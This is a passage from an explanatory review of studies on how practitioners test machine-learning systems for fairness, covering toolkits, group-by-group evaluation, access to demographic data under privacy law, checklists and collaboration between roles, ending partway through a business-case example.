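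Engineers who understood the technical advice reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and their models turned out worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. Those who understood it may also have been better engineers, so it is hard to say how much the advice itself helped. The result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to solve the problem with better documentation, because the advice came in a short paper that avoided jargon.

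Cowgill and colleagues also found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased code. However, averaging the predictions of a man's model and a woman's model gave better results than averaging those of two men's models, because two men's models tended to make the same errors.

The published summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and predicting test scores for a course grade is very different from running a product. Still, the finding that data is important agrees with what product teams told Holstein and colleagues in 2019. Most of them preferred changing the data to changing the algorithm.

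### What predicts whether people use a toolkit

Voria, Lambiase and colleagues (2024), in *From Expectation to Habit*, surveyed 181 people from the software industry using a standard questionnaire on why people take up new technology. They recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The questionnaire covered how useful, easy to use and enjoyable respondents expected fairness toolkits to be, whether colleagues and managers wanted them to use one, whether they had the necessary support, and whether using one had become a habit. The researchers then estimated how well each answer predicted respondents' intention to use a toolkit and how often they said they used one.

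The belief that a toolkit would help with the job (expected performance) was the best predictor of intention to use one, followed by habit. Habit was the best predictor of actual use, ahead of intention. Ease of use, enjoyment, other people's opinions and organisational support had no statistically significant effect.

Voria and colleagues conclude that practitioners decide for themselves whether to use a toolkit, based on what it can do, and that companies should demonstrate the benefits and build toolkits into daily routines. The first recommendation seems sound. The finding about habit doesn't explain how people start using a toolkit, and it is close to circular, since people who use something often will naturally call it a habit.

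The result on organisational support is harder to accept because so many practitioners elsewhere complain that they lack time and backing. The sample may explain this result. The researchers gave priority to people who already knew fairness toolkits well from their work, which would leave out many whose employers had never given them a chance to try one. Only 14% of respondents were data analysts, data engineers or data scientists, the people most likely to use a toolkit. A survey of 181 people can also miss a modest effect.

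Several participants in the study by Balayn and colleagues, by contrast, said that whether they investigated harms depended on getting time or money to do so, and that the people who commissioned a model made the final decision on releasing it. One doubted that a company could publicly admit to using a method that flips some of a model's outputs to make the results fairer, because people would object to the deliberate adjustment. Practitioners under these constraints may not use a toolkit even if they think highly of it.

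### Testers, and a chatbot to help them

De Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, set out to interview testers, who look for faults before release, at a South American software company with 1,200 employees. They soon found that other people were doing much of the fairness testing. Of the 22 people they eventually interviewed, nine were data scientists, only four were testers, and the rest were mainly designers and programmers. The interviewees worked on four projects, including a sign-language translator and a face-recognition system.

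Teams mostly improvised their methods. They changed details in images, such as a person's shirt or hands, to see whether the model's answer changed, and created artificial images of kinds of people missing from the data. Data scientists repeatedly ran tests and made adjustments, while testers usually helped define the scenarios. Interviewees blamed poor data, pressure to deliver, a lack of suitable tools and metrics, gaps in their knowledge, and models whose behaviour they could not explain.

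Some interviewees said they checked for bias using accuracy, precision and recall, which are ordinary measures of performance. These can reveal unfairness if a team calculates them separately for each group, but an overall figure can hide it. If 90% of users belong to group A and the model is right for 95% of them, it could be right for only 55% of group B and still have an overall accuracy of 91%. One interviewee made much the same point about unbalanced data.

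The specialised tools that de Souza Santos and colleagues describe were for generating data or analysing text, not computing fairness metrics. So even in 2024, when the interviews took place, staff at a large company could care about bias and test for it without relying on a fairness toolkit. But the interviews covered only one company, and at 15 to 25 minutes each, they left little time for detail.

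Two of the same researchers helped build Bita, the chatbot for fairness testing that Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2025. A tester describes a system in ordinary language. Bita searches a collection of fairness research for relevant passages and gives them to a large language model, which writes the answer. Bita can suggest possible sources of bias, look for gaps in a test plan, and write a charter, a short brief on what a tester should explore.

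The researchers tried Bita on descriptions of two real systems. For a sign-language translator, it flagged that the test plan included no older signers and no variation in signing speed. For a "smart lipstick" application, it recommended tests with different skin tones and with users who have limited control of their movements. These sensible suggestions address a weakness of ordinary toolkits, which compare only the groups a user has thought of.

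Nobody has yet shown that Bita helps testers. The researchers used a fixed set of prompts and involved no professional testers, and they call their findings preliminary. They also compared Bita with 42 existing tools on six criteria, and only Bita met them all. But the criteria include having a conversational interface and drawing on the fairness literature, which are Bita's distinguishing features. The comparison is also unreliable because the text lists 39 of the tools as detecting bias, while the accompanying table lists only 22 as doing so and leaves out AIF360, whose main function is to compute fairness metrics.

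### Do toolkits narrow the problem?

A more fundamental criticism, made by Selbst and colleagues in 2019 and taken up by Deng and colleagues in their study of toolkits, is that toolkits present a social question as a technical one. If practitioners treat fairness as a property of a model, they can leave out the people and institutions that determine how the model affects people. For example, a lender might equalise approval rates between two groups while charging interest that ruins borrowers in both. The toolkit would still report success, because it doesn't measure whether the loans harm borrowers.

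*Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong et al., 2023) extends the criticism to ethics toolkits in general. Its examples are more varied than the software packages in the studies above, and include worksheets for civil-society organisations, exercises for designers and a guide for executives. But toolkits that compute fairness metrics are mostly for programmers, so a company that relies on them leaves fairness to the people who can run the code.

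Several experienced practitioners had come to similar conclusions on their own. More than half of the more experienced participants in the study by Balayn and colleagues raised concerns about toolkits, for instance that they could discourage critical thinking or lead people to look for a technical fix. One said that for many companies fairness was "just a small checkbox".

A free toolkit with examples makes it easier to start working on fairness. A practitioner who would never read a paper on discrimination might run a quick check, notice a gap and investigate, as one participant imagined. Another participant, who had seen a toolkit for the first time, said it had made them realise that bias could come from more than the dataset. Some experienced users valued toolkits for explaining the subject to business colleagues who couldn't code. Discovering that there are dozens of metrics may also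 lead people to suspect that fairness is not a matter of following five steps.

The evidence from Balayn and colleagues supports parts of both arguments. Toolkits made newcomers more attentive to unequal outputs, which is what toolkits measure. They had no visible effect on whether people considered other harms, such as intrusive data collection or a system that nobody should build, so there is little sign that they drove out broader concerns. Most newcomers had few such concerns to begin with, and still had few after an hour or two with a toolkit.

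Conversation seems to have been more useful than learning from code. Seven participants had spent time with fairness researchers and three had worked with interdisciplinary teams. All ten judged metrics by whether they suited the case. By contrast, half of those who had learned about metrics mainly from code looked at every metric without reflecting on what the metrics meant. People who seek out researchers may already be more thoughtful, so this doesn't prove that the conversations helped. But one company had invited a Fairlearn developer to run workshops, and an employee remembered the message that putting fairness into code would achieve little if people didn't understand what they were doing.

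## Assessing a product's performance group by group

A disaggregated evaluation measures a system's performance separately for each group instead of only on average. Participants in the 2022 toolkit study could compare boys with girls as soon as they had a model, because the school records included a column for sex. But a product team first has to decide which groups to compare, and often can't tell which users belong to them.

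Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, helped teams at three technology companies plan disaggregated evaluations of their own products, and recorded where the teams got stuck. Thirty-three practitioners from ten teams took part. The researchers interviewed a product manager from each team, then held two 90-minute workshops, two to six weeks apart, with several members of the team. Seven teams completed both parts. Six made language software, such as chatbots and text prediction, and the seventh made a fraud detector.

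In the workshops, each team had to decide what good performance meant and how to measure it, where people would use the product, which groups to examine, what data the assessment would need and how to tell whether the results were fair. The researchers encouraged the teams to continue discussing these questions between workshops, but none did. The study covers only planning, so it can't show how many plans led to an evaluation.

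### Choosing a metric

Some products have a standard measure of performance, such as word error rate for speech recognition, which a team can simply calculate for each group. Most of the teams had no such measure.

A text-prediction team normally judged its product by how often people accepted its suggestions. But one group may accept fewer suggestions because the ones it gets are worse, or because its members type differently. Equal acceptance rates can also hide an offensive suggestion that only one group sees. The team therefore invented metrics for the quality of suggestions and the severity of failures. Other teams also devised new metrics but could not agree whether to use them in the evaluation.

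The fraud team, whose software checked transactions on money-transfer platforms, faced a conflict of interests. Fraud specialists wanted a strict model, while the business side did not want to flag nearly every client, and one practitioner said the dispute "came close to becoming a literal fight". The team got the two sides to agree on how to measure overall performance, but they did not discuss fairness. Nobody consulted the people whose transfers the software might wrongly flag, who would presumably care most about the false positive rate. When the workshop turned to fairness, the team felt unable to choose a metric without consulting its clients. Its manager said that the customer, which was the platform, defined the best metric.

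### Choosing the groups

Every team named more groups than it could examine, and participants argued more about which to put first than about anything else in the workshops. Several practitioners wanted to start with the groups that would suffer the worst harm. They had no measurements of harm, so they had to guess, and some suggested multiplying the severity of a harm by the number of users affected. This formula will rarely put a small minority first. For example, a harm with a severity score of 10 that affects 1,000 people totals 10,000, while a harm with a score of 2 that affects 100,000 people totals 200,000, so the milder harm takes priority.

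Three of the seven teams considered starting with whatever was easiest to fix. One practitioner mentioned British English, which the team could deal with quickly, but its speakers are unlikely to be the people the product serves worst. Teams also asked which failures might go viral or make headlines. This approach favours people who use social media and can get attention there.

Customers and markets had a more lasting influence. On almost every team, practitioners said their company ranked markets in tiers by business opportunity. A language product might start with English in North America and reach a third-tier language two years later. If fairness testing follows the same order, speakers of that language get both the product and the testing last. Companies entered new markets when they saw an opportunity, seemingly regardless of testing, and many teams felt pressure to release first and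 assess fairness later.

Practitioners knew they needed outside help, for example from native speakers of a dialect or experts on the harms that non-binary people experience. But they usually consulted only customers and users, often just for feedback on the product. Without other contacts, teams relied on their own members' experiences, and one product manager acknowledged that they might be looking for different harms from those customers experienced.

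The 2026 review by Deng and colleagues found that, since 2023, more companies have asked users to help test products for harm. They usually involve users late, once the main features are fixed, and often through user researchers rather than directly. Companies also struggle to recruit people from marginalised groups, partly because of restrictions on collecting demographic data.

Several practitioners wanted their company to issue a list of groups that every team had to consider, so that teams wouldn't have to repeat the same argument or make the decision themselves. Few people feel entitled to make that decision, according to *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues, 2020), which drew on interviews with 38 practitioners at 26 organisations. No list could cover every combination of attributes, since five attributes with four options each already give 4⁵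 = 1,024 groups. An official list can also be used against people who examine groups that aren't on it. When one researcher found that a product worked badly for a particular group, the policy team asked why anyone was testing for something the company had no policy on. A substantial minority of interviewees had shelved work on groups that their organisation did not expect them to examine.

### Obtaining data

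An evaluation needs enough examples from each group, labels showing who belongs to it, and realistic variety within it. For instance, speech recordings from older women should not all come from one quiet room. Teams in the study by Madaio and colleagues struggled to get even the labels, because their companies' privacy rules restricted access to demographic data and few people had experience collecting it.

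Three teams considered asking colleagues to volunteer their data and demographic details. This is quick and raises fewer privacy problems, but a technology company's employees do not represent its users well. One practitioner pointed out that the data would come from people who type and talk like those building the system. A test on such data might miss a performance gap because the data would include hardly anyone the product serves badly.

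Collecting better data costs money, and managers wanted evidence of a problem before paying for it. Several teams complained that they could get this evidence only by doing the evaluation they were requesting money for.

### Deciding what difference matters

Even with data, a team has to decide how large a gap must be before it acts. A gap in a small sample may be due to chance. Suppose a speech recogniser fails for 10% of all users, and a team tests it on 20 people with a particular accent. It fails for four of them, or 20%. If the true rate for this accent were also 10%, a sample of 20 would still include four or more failures about 13% of the time. If it failed for 40 people out of 200, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. A product with millions of users has the opposite problem, because even a gap of a tenth of a percentage point can be statistically significant, and the team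 then has to judge whether it does any real harm.

Madaio and colleagues report little about how teams approached this step. Elsewhere, practitioners were most confident where they had an outside standard. Under a rule of thumb in US employment, an adverse impact ratio below four-fifths (0.8) is a sign of possible discrimination. This ratio is the protected group's selection rate divided by the comparison group's. The loan model in the first section approved 32% of group B and 50% of group A, so its ratio of 0.64 would fall below the threshold.

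The four-fifths rule gives people a threshold to act on, but it is arbitrary and covers only selection rates. A chatbot team can't use it to decide how many more rude replies one group may receive than another. US lenders have tested for discrimination for decades, yet they also use varying thresholds, according to *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 35 interviews with engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors.

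### Why organisations don't know who their users are

Almost everyone Andrus and colleagues interviewed described access to demographic data as a significant barrier. Nearly every company that collected its own data had users' gender and age. Data on race was rare outside employment, healthcare and some financial services, so most practitioners did not try to test for racial bias. Companies that sold software to other businesses had little sensitive data of any kind, because the users were their clients' rather than their own.

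Privacy law is one reason it is hard to assess a product's performance group by group. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts race, but not gender or age, in a "special category" of data that organisations may not process by default. The GDPR influenced decisions even though about 80% of the interviewees worked in the United States. Few interviewees regarded it as a complete ban, and the UK's data-protection regulator had published guidance on using such data lawfully to assess fairness. But privacy teams also apply the principle that a company should collect only the data it needs, and it is hard to show that a fairness test is necessary before anyone knows what it will find.

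Discrimination laws differ on whether companies may collect demographic data. In the United States, mortgage lenders must record applicants' demographic details, while lenders offering other kinds of credit are mostly barred from doing so. Employers often have race and gender data from a government form and can use it for testing. In less regulated industries, practitioners described a lot of uncertainty, which usually led them to do nothing.

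Fear of liability also discourages companies from testing a product's performance group by group. If a company measures a gap and doesn't close it, someone could use the results as evidence in court, and the company may not know how to close it. A company that never collects the data avoids this risk, although the gap remains. Company lawyers therefore weigh the benefit of testing against the risk that the results will leak or come out in a lawsuit, which is rational from the company's point of view.

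Users also distrust companies that ask for demographic data. When a social-media team surveyed users about giving more of this information to make search results more varied, people objected that the company would use it to decide what to hide from them. Some practitioners also doubted that data collected for fairness would be safe from other uses. However, several interviewees said that their companies had begun limited data collection after people complained about biased services.

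Andrus and colleagues recruited interviewees partly through their professional networks and sought people involved in this work, so the study can't show how common each reason is across industry. It also predates the EU AI Act. But later studies by Madaio and colleagues and by Deng and colleagues report the same conflict between privacy rules and testing.

### Inferring race from names and addresses

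US lenders often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) to estimate an applicant's race. It starts with the racial make-up of people with the applicant's surname, then adjusts this using the applicant's address. Suppose half of the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and the applicant's neighbourhood is home to one in 10,000 of the country's Black people and one in 40,000 of its white people. A Black person is four times as likely as a white person to live there, so the estimated probability that the applicant is Black rises from 50% to 80%.

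BISG became common in lending because the US consumer-finance regulator used it and indicated that lenders could too, which spared them from asking customers directly. Practitioners in hiring, who often have real data, were appalled by the idea of guessing somebody's race.

The guesses are often wrong, and the errors can hide a disparity. Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of two groups and approves 50 from group A and 35 from group B. An inference method mislabels 20 people in each group, and these people are approved at the same rate as the rest of their actual group. The people labelled A then include 80 members of group A, with 40 approvals, and 20 members of group B, with 7 approvals.

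| | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Gap | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True groups | 50 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 15 points | 0.70 |
| Inferred groups | 47 of 100 | 38 of 100 | 9 points | 0.81 |

The lender's decisions are the same in both rows, but the model fails the four-fifths rule with the true group labels and passes with the inferred ones. When the groups are the same size and a share e of each is mislabelled, the measured gap is (1 − 2e) times the real one. Here, the measured gap is 0.6 × 15 = 9. If half of the labels in each group were wrong, the measured gap would be zero.

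Errors that depend on where people live are harder to correct, because address can also affect approval. Suppose the 20 mislabelled people from group B live in richer, mostly group A neighbourhoods, and the lender approves 10 of them. The 20 mislabelled people from group A live in poorer neighbourhoods, and the lender approves 7. The people labelled A now have 43 + 10 = 53 approvals, and those labelled B have 25 + 7 = 32. The measured gap is 21 points, but the real gap is still 15. A lender that knows only the overall error rate cannot tell whether BISG understates or exaggerates the disparity.

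Some practitioners use a rougher substitute, such as a customer's subscription level as a sign of income. They treat a large difference between groups as a reason to investigate rather than as a measurement, which seems sensible as long as nobody later mistakes it for one. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) reviews six types of method for incomplete demographic data. Some metrics need no demographic data.

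### Asking people directly

Voluntary surveys avoid guessing, but few people answer them. One participant in the study by Andrus and colleagues said a lender's optional surveys got so few responses that the lender used them only to check data inferred from other sources. The people who do answer may also be unrepresentative. If people the product has treated badly are the least willing to help the company, the survey will miss many of them and make the product look fairer than it is.

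Answers can also be ambiguous. One platform's "unknown" gender category included both people who had declined to answer and people who had never entered anything. In hiring, a practitioner complained that the official form's six options for race and two for gender did not suit many people. More detailed options would describe them better but produce smaller groups, where measured differences in performance could again be due to chance.

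Healthcare organisations found it easier to assess performance by group because they often needed demographic data for treatment anyway. One found that a model predicted worse outcomes from sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, for people who spoke English as a second language. Staff discovered that part of the problem was a lack of information about the illness in Spanish. They would have missed this if they had deleted the language column to avoid discrimination.

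### Letting an outsider hold the data

Alternatively, people can give their details to an organisation they trust more than the company. The two organisations can then calculate fairness metrics together without showing each other their records, using secure multi-party computation. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for hiring. Suppose an applicant's group is coded as 1, and the trusted organisation picks a random number, say 37. It keeps either 1 + 37 = 38 or 1 − 37 = −36 and gives the other number to the employer. The average of the two numbers is 1, but neither reveals the code by itself. The software combines them in encrypted form and releases only the result, such as the hiring rate for each group.

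This adds no error to the calculation. But the outsider receives each applicant's answer before splitting it, so applicants still have to trust the outsider, and the result covers only those who volunteer. The outsider may also have to decide which groups to compare, without knowing the product as well as the company does.

In a survey of 833 European job seekers, He and colleagues found that people trusted research centres more than commercial companies to do the monitoring. Respondents put privacy risks first when they ranked the features of a monitoring scheme directly, but gave more weight to the fairness goal and payment when they chose between complete scenarios. The schemes were hypothetical, so respondents may be more careful with their real data.

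Other techniques protect privacy by changing the data. An organisation can add random noise to group totals, but this can hide a real difference when the group is small. Research cited by He and colleagues found that the metrics were reliable with 1,000 people under moderate protection, but that much stricter protection required more than 5,000. An organisation can also generate artificial records that imitate the real ones, but these may reproduce the original biases or differ from reality in ways that spoil the test.

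### What EU law now allows

In its original form, Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act let providers (developers) of high-risk systems process special-category data only where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include those used in hiring.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, widened this permission by replacing Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a. The permission now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and developers and users of other AI systems and models. For these added groups, the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. According to the regulation, bias can also arise from how an organisation uses a system, and systems outside the high-risk category can do harm too, for example by helping to decide who gets a public permit.

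Everyone who relies on Article 4a must meet the same conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
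- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not do.

The strict-necessity requirement was in dispute during the negotiations. In January 2026, EU data-protection authorities recommended keeping it, the National Law Review reported. The final agreement reinstated it, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. As of July 2026, a separate proposal to amend the GDPR still had to go through the legislative process, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

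Article 4a gives companies a clearer answer to the objection that privacy law forbids testing. They can rely on it now, although the main requirements for high-risk systems, including the duty to examine data for bias, apply only from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Article 4a does not require the newly included organisations to look for bias. It also does not make users answer a survey, or protect a company that finds discrimination and fails to correct it. Its ban on access by other parties may be hard to reconcile with letting a trusted outsider hold the data, an arrangement users may prefer.

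## Checklists, individual advocates and cooperation between roles

Permission to collect sensitive data helps little if nobody in a company has the job of testing for fairness. A checklist can make such testing a regular part of building a product, and people who can't program can use it. Several organisations had published ethics checklists by 2019, but most consisted of yes-or-no questions, and few of their designers had worked with the people who would have to answer them.

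*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) describes a fairness checklist that the researchers designed with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. The researchers were cautious because of how checklists had worked in other fields. Misuse of checklists led to several airline crashes in the 1980s, and later research found that pilots skipped items that seemed to duplicate other checks. Surgeons at first refused to use checklists.

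### Designing the checklist

Madaio and colleagues began with 14 interviews about how practitioners dealt with fairness and what they would want from a checklist. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and some colleagues drafted a checklist from existing ones and from research. The team then held 27 workshops in two rounds. Participants attached notes to items they wanted to change and put coloured dots on those their team would find especially easy or hard. In the second round, they also commented on storyboards, short sequences of drawings that showed a checklist working well or badly in a company. The researchers revised the checklist after each round.

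It has six stages, with several items in each.

| Stage | Example of what the team should do |
|---|---|
| Envision | Consider the system's purpose, who will use it or feel its effects, and how each group might benefit |
| Define | Specify the data the system needs, and look for ways this choice could harm particular groups |
| Prototype | Test the system with varied users, even if it already meets the team's fairness criteria |
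| Build | Ask members of relevant groups and subject experts for their concerns |
| Launch | Set up a way to respond to complaints and outside audits |
| Evolve | Monitor the fairness criteria, and revise the system or consider shutting it down if it fails them |

The first two stages cover choices that a team has usually made before it can compute a fairness metric. In *AI Fairness Checklist*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues suggest working through the first stage at times such as planning meetings or a "pre-mortem", in which people imagine that a project has failed and ask why. They also say that completing the items will not guarantee fairness.

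Most participants thought they would struggle with checklist items that required opinions from the different groups a product might affect, because they lacked the resources or suitable research methods. Several also said that fairness would be hard to monitor after release. At that point, their teams typically tracked things like speed, revenue and user numbers, but not fairness, even if they had tested for it before launch.

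### Why practitioners wanted a checklist and distrusted it

Many participants feared missing a harm because they did not know what to look for. They also thought that an official checklist would secure time for the work. One explained that an overloaded team first drops whatever is not an official process, however much its members care about fairness.

A checklist could also protect the person who raises a problem. An employee who holds up a project on their own initiative may look like a troublemaker, but an official list makes raising the problem part of their job. One participant said that a list of accessibility requirements, meant to make products usable by people with disabilities, had allowed a single employee to ask for a review. The same participant said that teams now delayed products with accessibility problems that they would once have released. Many participants believed that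 fairness would get similar treatment only if senior managers made it a priority.

Their main fear was that people would tick off the items and then consider the product fair. One had seen teams do this with a security checklist and end up with insecure products. Another pointed out that numerical targets would be easy to game. A third said that companies reward product managers in ways that encourage them to look as if they have done the right thing.

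For these reasons, the checklist contains no thresholds. Teams are meant to "scrutinize" their plans and define their own fairness criteria. The researchers modelled it on checklists in structural engineering, which are used to make sure that the right people have met and discussed the risks.

This makes the checklist harder to game but harder to enforce. A team can discuss possible harms for five minutes and tick the item, and an outsider would struggle to show that the discussion was inadequate. The four-fifths rule is crude, but anyone with the figures can check whether a system meets it.

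The checklist was still a draft, so the study shows what practitioners expected of it, not whether it makes products fairer. Madaio and colleagues planned to try it with teams later.

### Advocates without support

The 2020 study's most important finding is that, without a checklist, fairness work depended mostly on individuals who cared about it. People noticed problems by chance and discussed them with whoever sat nearby or passed in the corridor. Projects had no set point for raising a concern, so one participant could do it only by being an "annoying squeaky wheel". Another said "I get paid to go fast" and that a company which took three years over a product would die.

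Some participants wanted to speak up more but worried about their careers. One recalled a panel at which senior staff told an audience full of junior designers to act ethically and not worry about their careers. The participant thought this was easy for senior people to say.

A company that relies on such people is also vulnerable, because its fairness testing may end when one of them leaves or changes teams.

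### Adapting the checklist

Four years later, in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 13 practitioners at seven organisations how they would adapt the checklist to their own products. Participants described a recent project, edited the checklist while thinking aloud, and drew storyboards of how their team would use it.

Only three of the 13 had used this checklist before, and one had used a different ethics checklist. The others were mostly imagining what they would do. In their 2026 review, Deng and colleagues cite the study as a sign that practitioners now adapt checklists and build them into their work, but the study is better evidence of what adapting a checklist involves than of how many practitioners do it.

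Teams have to adapt a general checklist to their project and turn its items into tasks before it can save them any work. One consultant's team went through its ethics checklist in a meeting at the start of each project and added matters specific to healthcare, such as US rules on patients' privacy. Others wanted to skip stages that did not apply or regroup the items by theme. One participant loved a question about whom the system would give power to or take power from, but expected colleagues to ask what they should do about it. If a lender decided to write an appeals procedure for rejected applicants, for example, it would still have to find someone to write it and set a deadline.

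Many participants wanted to add these tasks to the project management software their teams already used. Madaio and colleagues point out that such software often treats a task as finished once someone completes it, but a team may have to return to a fairness question each time the product changes.

The adaptation can be useful in itself because it requires people to talk to each other. The consultant said that if someone later asked whether the model included race or gender, the team could refer to its first meeting, where it had agreed that it needed those details to measure the effect on each group. A similar early conversation might have stopped participants in the 2022 toolkit study from dropping or ignoring the sex column.

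Participants generally expected product managers, who already handled compliance, to adapt the checklist. It was much less clear who should judge whether a team had completed an item properly, or who could stop a launch if the results were bad. One participant wanted a trained adviser to approve the work. The consultant was wary of handing the checklist to a compliance officer, because people might then treat it as busywork. The consultant also said that the checklist was for people acting in good faith, but didn't know how to get a whole company to do so.

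### No owner, no measure, no action before a scandal

In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) examined the organisations around such advocates. In late 2019, they interviewed 26 people, at 19 organisations, whose work affected machine-learning products and included some responsible AI. Fourteen did this work alone, and 11 did it in addition to their official jobs. The researchers had looked for people already active in the field, so the study missed companies without advocates, where fairness probably got even less attention.

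Interviewees often did not know who was responsible for what. One said people responded to the subject by asking "Whose job is this?" Several thought their own seniority was the only reason colleagues listened to their concerns. A data scientist who volunteered with a responsible AI team had noticed ethical problems, but more senior people made the decisions and did not welcome scrutiny.

Performance measures were another barrier. Product teams counted clicks, new customers and customers lost, and most interviewees found it hard to express the value of their work in those terms. Many of one team's volunteers did not know how to present this work in their performance reviews. For example, an engineer who spent a month increasing clicks by 2% could report that figure at the end of the year, but one who spent the month finding and fixing a bias before launch would have no similar figure, because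 the scandal they prevented never happened.

Most organisations acted only under outside pressure, usually from the press. Some interviewees exploited this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica found out about a problem. In several cases, the company formed a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to go into service. One interviewee circulated screenshots of bad results among influential colleagues to win their support. This tactic favours problems that are visible in a single picture, such as an offensive image caption, over those that appear only when someone compares many decisions, such as a lender's higher error rate for one group.

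A few interviewees described stress related to the work, and some respondents had left their organisations by October 2020. It is hard to say whether the work contributed to their leaving without knowing how many colleagues in other jobs also left.

Most interviewees hoped that every new feature would need a responsible AI review before release. They also wanted product teams' targets to include responsible AI work and senior managers to admit failures publicly. A few organisations had already begun to make such changes, with review processes for their models or paid jobs that explicitly included responsible AI.

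Rakova and colleagues also ran a workshop at a machine-learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed a fictional company. Several groups recommended that people at many levels, from employees with whistleblower protection to oversight committees and board members, be able to stop a system with a veto that nobody could overrule. This goes further than the 2020 checklist, which prompts a team to consider stopping but gives nobody the authority to require it.

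A veto would stop managers from ignoring advocates, but a company seems very unlikely to give one to so many people. The attendees were also highly self-selected. Because fairness metrics conflict, two people could veto the same product for opposite reasons, and the company would still need someone to decide between them.

### What different roles miss

Even a company with clear responsibilities needs people in different jobs to understand each other. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 23 practitioners from 17 companies, all of whom had worked on fairness with colleagues in other roles. The researchers interviewed 17 of the practitioners and held five workshops that brought together people from different jobs and companies.

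According to participants, data scientists and engineers focused on a model's outputs and thought less about how customers would encounter them. Designers and product managers knew more about customers' concerns but might not know how to turn them into a test. Suppose users complain that an image captioner describes women by their looks and men by their jobs. A data scientist who compares error rates may find no gap, because every caption is accurate. A designer can see that something is wrong but may not be able to say what the data scientist should count. Such captions are an example of representational harm, which is harm done by how a system portrays a group. One subject expert discovered that some colleagues had never heard of it.

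People also underestimated how much work fairness takes. When a designer scheduled another fairness workshop, a data scientist asked whether the team hadn't already got the answer last time. Another participant complained that colleagues thought a fairness analysis meant taking some figures from a table and running a statistical test. The 2026 review by Deng and colleagues cites workshops in which designers and product managers said they often underestimated the resources and technical limitations involved in fairness testing.

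None of the 23 participants were lawyers, but the review found that people with a background in law or ethics often struggle to turn policies into instructions engineers can follow. It also found that engineers often lack training in explaining a fairness audit to managers and compliance staff. A data scientist can't tell from a policy against unfair treatment which error rates to equalise, and a table of error rates isn't enough for a lawyer to determine whether the company has broken the law.

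### Translators

No single role was responsible for closing these gaps, so people in many jobs took on the work themselves. One product manager turned regular team meetings into joint evaluations, where everyone discussed what false positives and false negatives would mean for the product. A data scientist in healthcare worked with user researchers on a glossary that explained fairness metrics through real situations. A designer brought a deck of cards with questions about ethics to help colleagues who did not know how to start. Others organised company-wide hackathons, a format engineers already knew and enjoyed.

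When managers would not support a separate fairness process, some participants added fairness to an existing one, which Deng and colleagues call "piggybacking". One data scientist had written a fairness checklist that the company rejected several times. A teammate then suggested adding the questions to the privacy assessment, which every product team had to complete before launch. The team no longer had to persuade anyone to fill in a form, and people elsewhere in the company began to ask how they could work on fairness.

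But all the participants who used privacy procedures in this way worked at companies with at least 25,000 employees, and a start-up may have no such procedures. Privacy rules may also prevent a team from getting the data it needs to answer the fairness questions. The data scientist doubted that the arrangement would last and wanted senior managers to fund fairness work properly.

Participants also used numbers to persuade technical colleagues. One product manager rated models from 1 to 10 and gave low scores to those with no fairness analysis, which engineers disliked. Another used a fairness toolkit because data scientists took the problem more seriously when they saw a figure for the gap between groups. Studies of individual programmers would miss this use of toolkits. However, the second product manager admitted that the figure was often an inaccurate guide to the real harm, so colleagues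 might improve the figure and think they had fixed the problem.

Most organisations did not consider fairness work in annual reviews. One machine-learning engineer wrote an introduction to fairness in their spare time, and it became standard material for new employees. It sometimes needed several major revisions in a week to keep up with research, yet managers usually overlooked such efforts. The engineer worked for a start-up that advised other companies on responsible AI, so even employers that sell this expertise may not reward employees for fairness work.

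Fairness work fell to a few motivated people. A research scientist described engineers and data scientists walking out of meetings and leaving most of the work to others. The engineer who wrote the introduction, a woman of colour, was frustrated that colleagues dodged responsibility but felt uncomfortable lecturing them on why fairness should come first. Everyone in the study had chosen to work on fairness, and their colleagues might explain their own behaviour differently, for example by saying that they left a meeting to meet a deadline.

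### Making a business case

According to the 2026 review by Deng and colleagues, many practitioners tried to convince managers that fairness is good for business. Participants in several studies told managers that fixing a bias before launch is cheaper than fixing it afterwards, and that fair products keep customers' trust and prevent lawsuits. Zimmer and colleagues (2022), whom the review cites, want companies to make the long-term financial value of responsible AI a core part of their strategy.

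The argument addresses the problem that Rakova's interviewees described, because it puts fairness in terms that a company already measures. It can help advocates get funding for staff and data, and an advocate who talks about lost customers is less likely to seem a nuisance. But it also affects which problems the company chooses to fix.

Suppose a speech recogniser works equally badly for two groups, one with 500,000 customers and the other with 20,000. Fixing the problem for either group would cost $100,000 and persuade 5% of its members to stay for another year, each paying $10.

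| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who stay | 25,000 | 1,000 |
| Extra revenue | $250,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of the fix | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Result | $150,000 gain | $90,000 loss |

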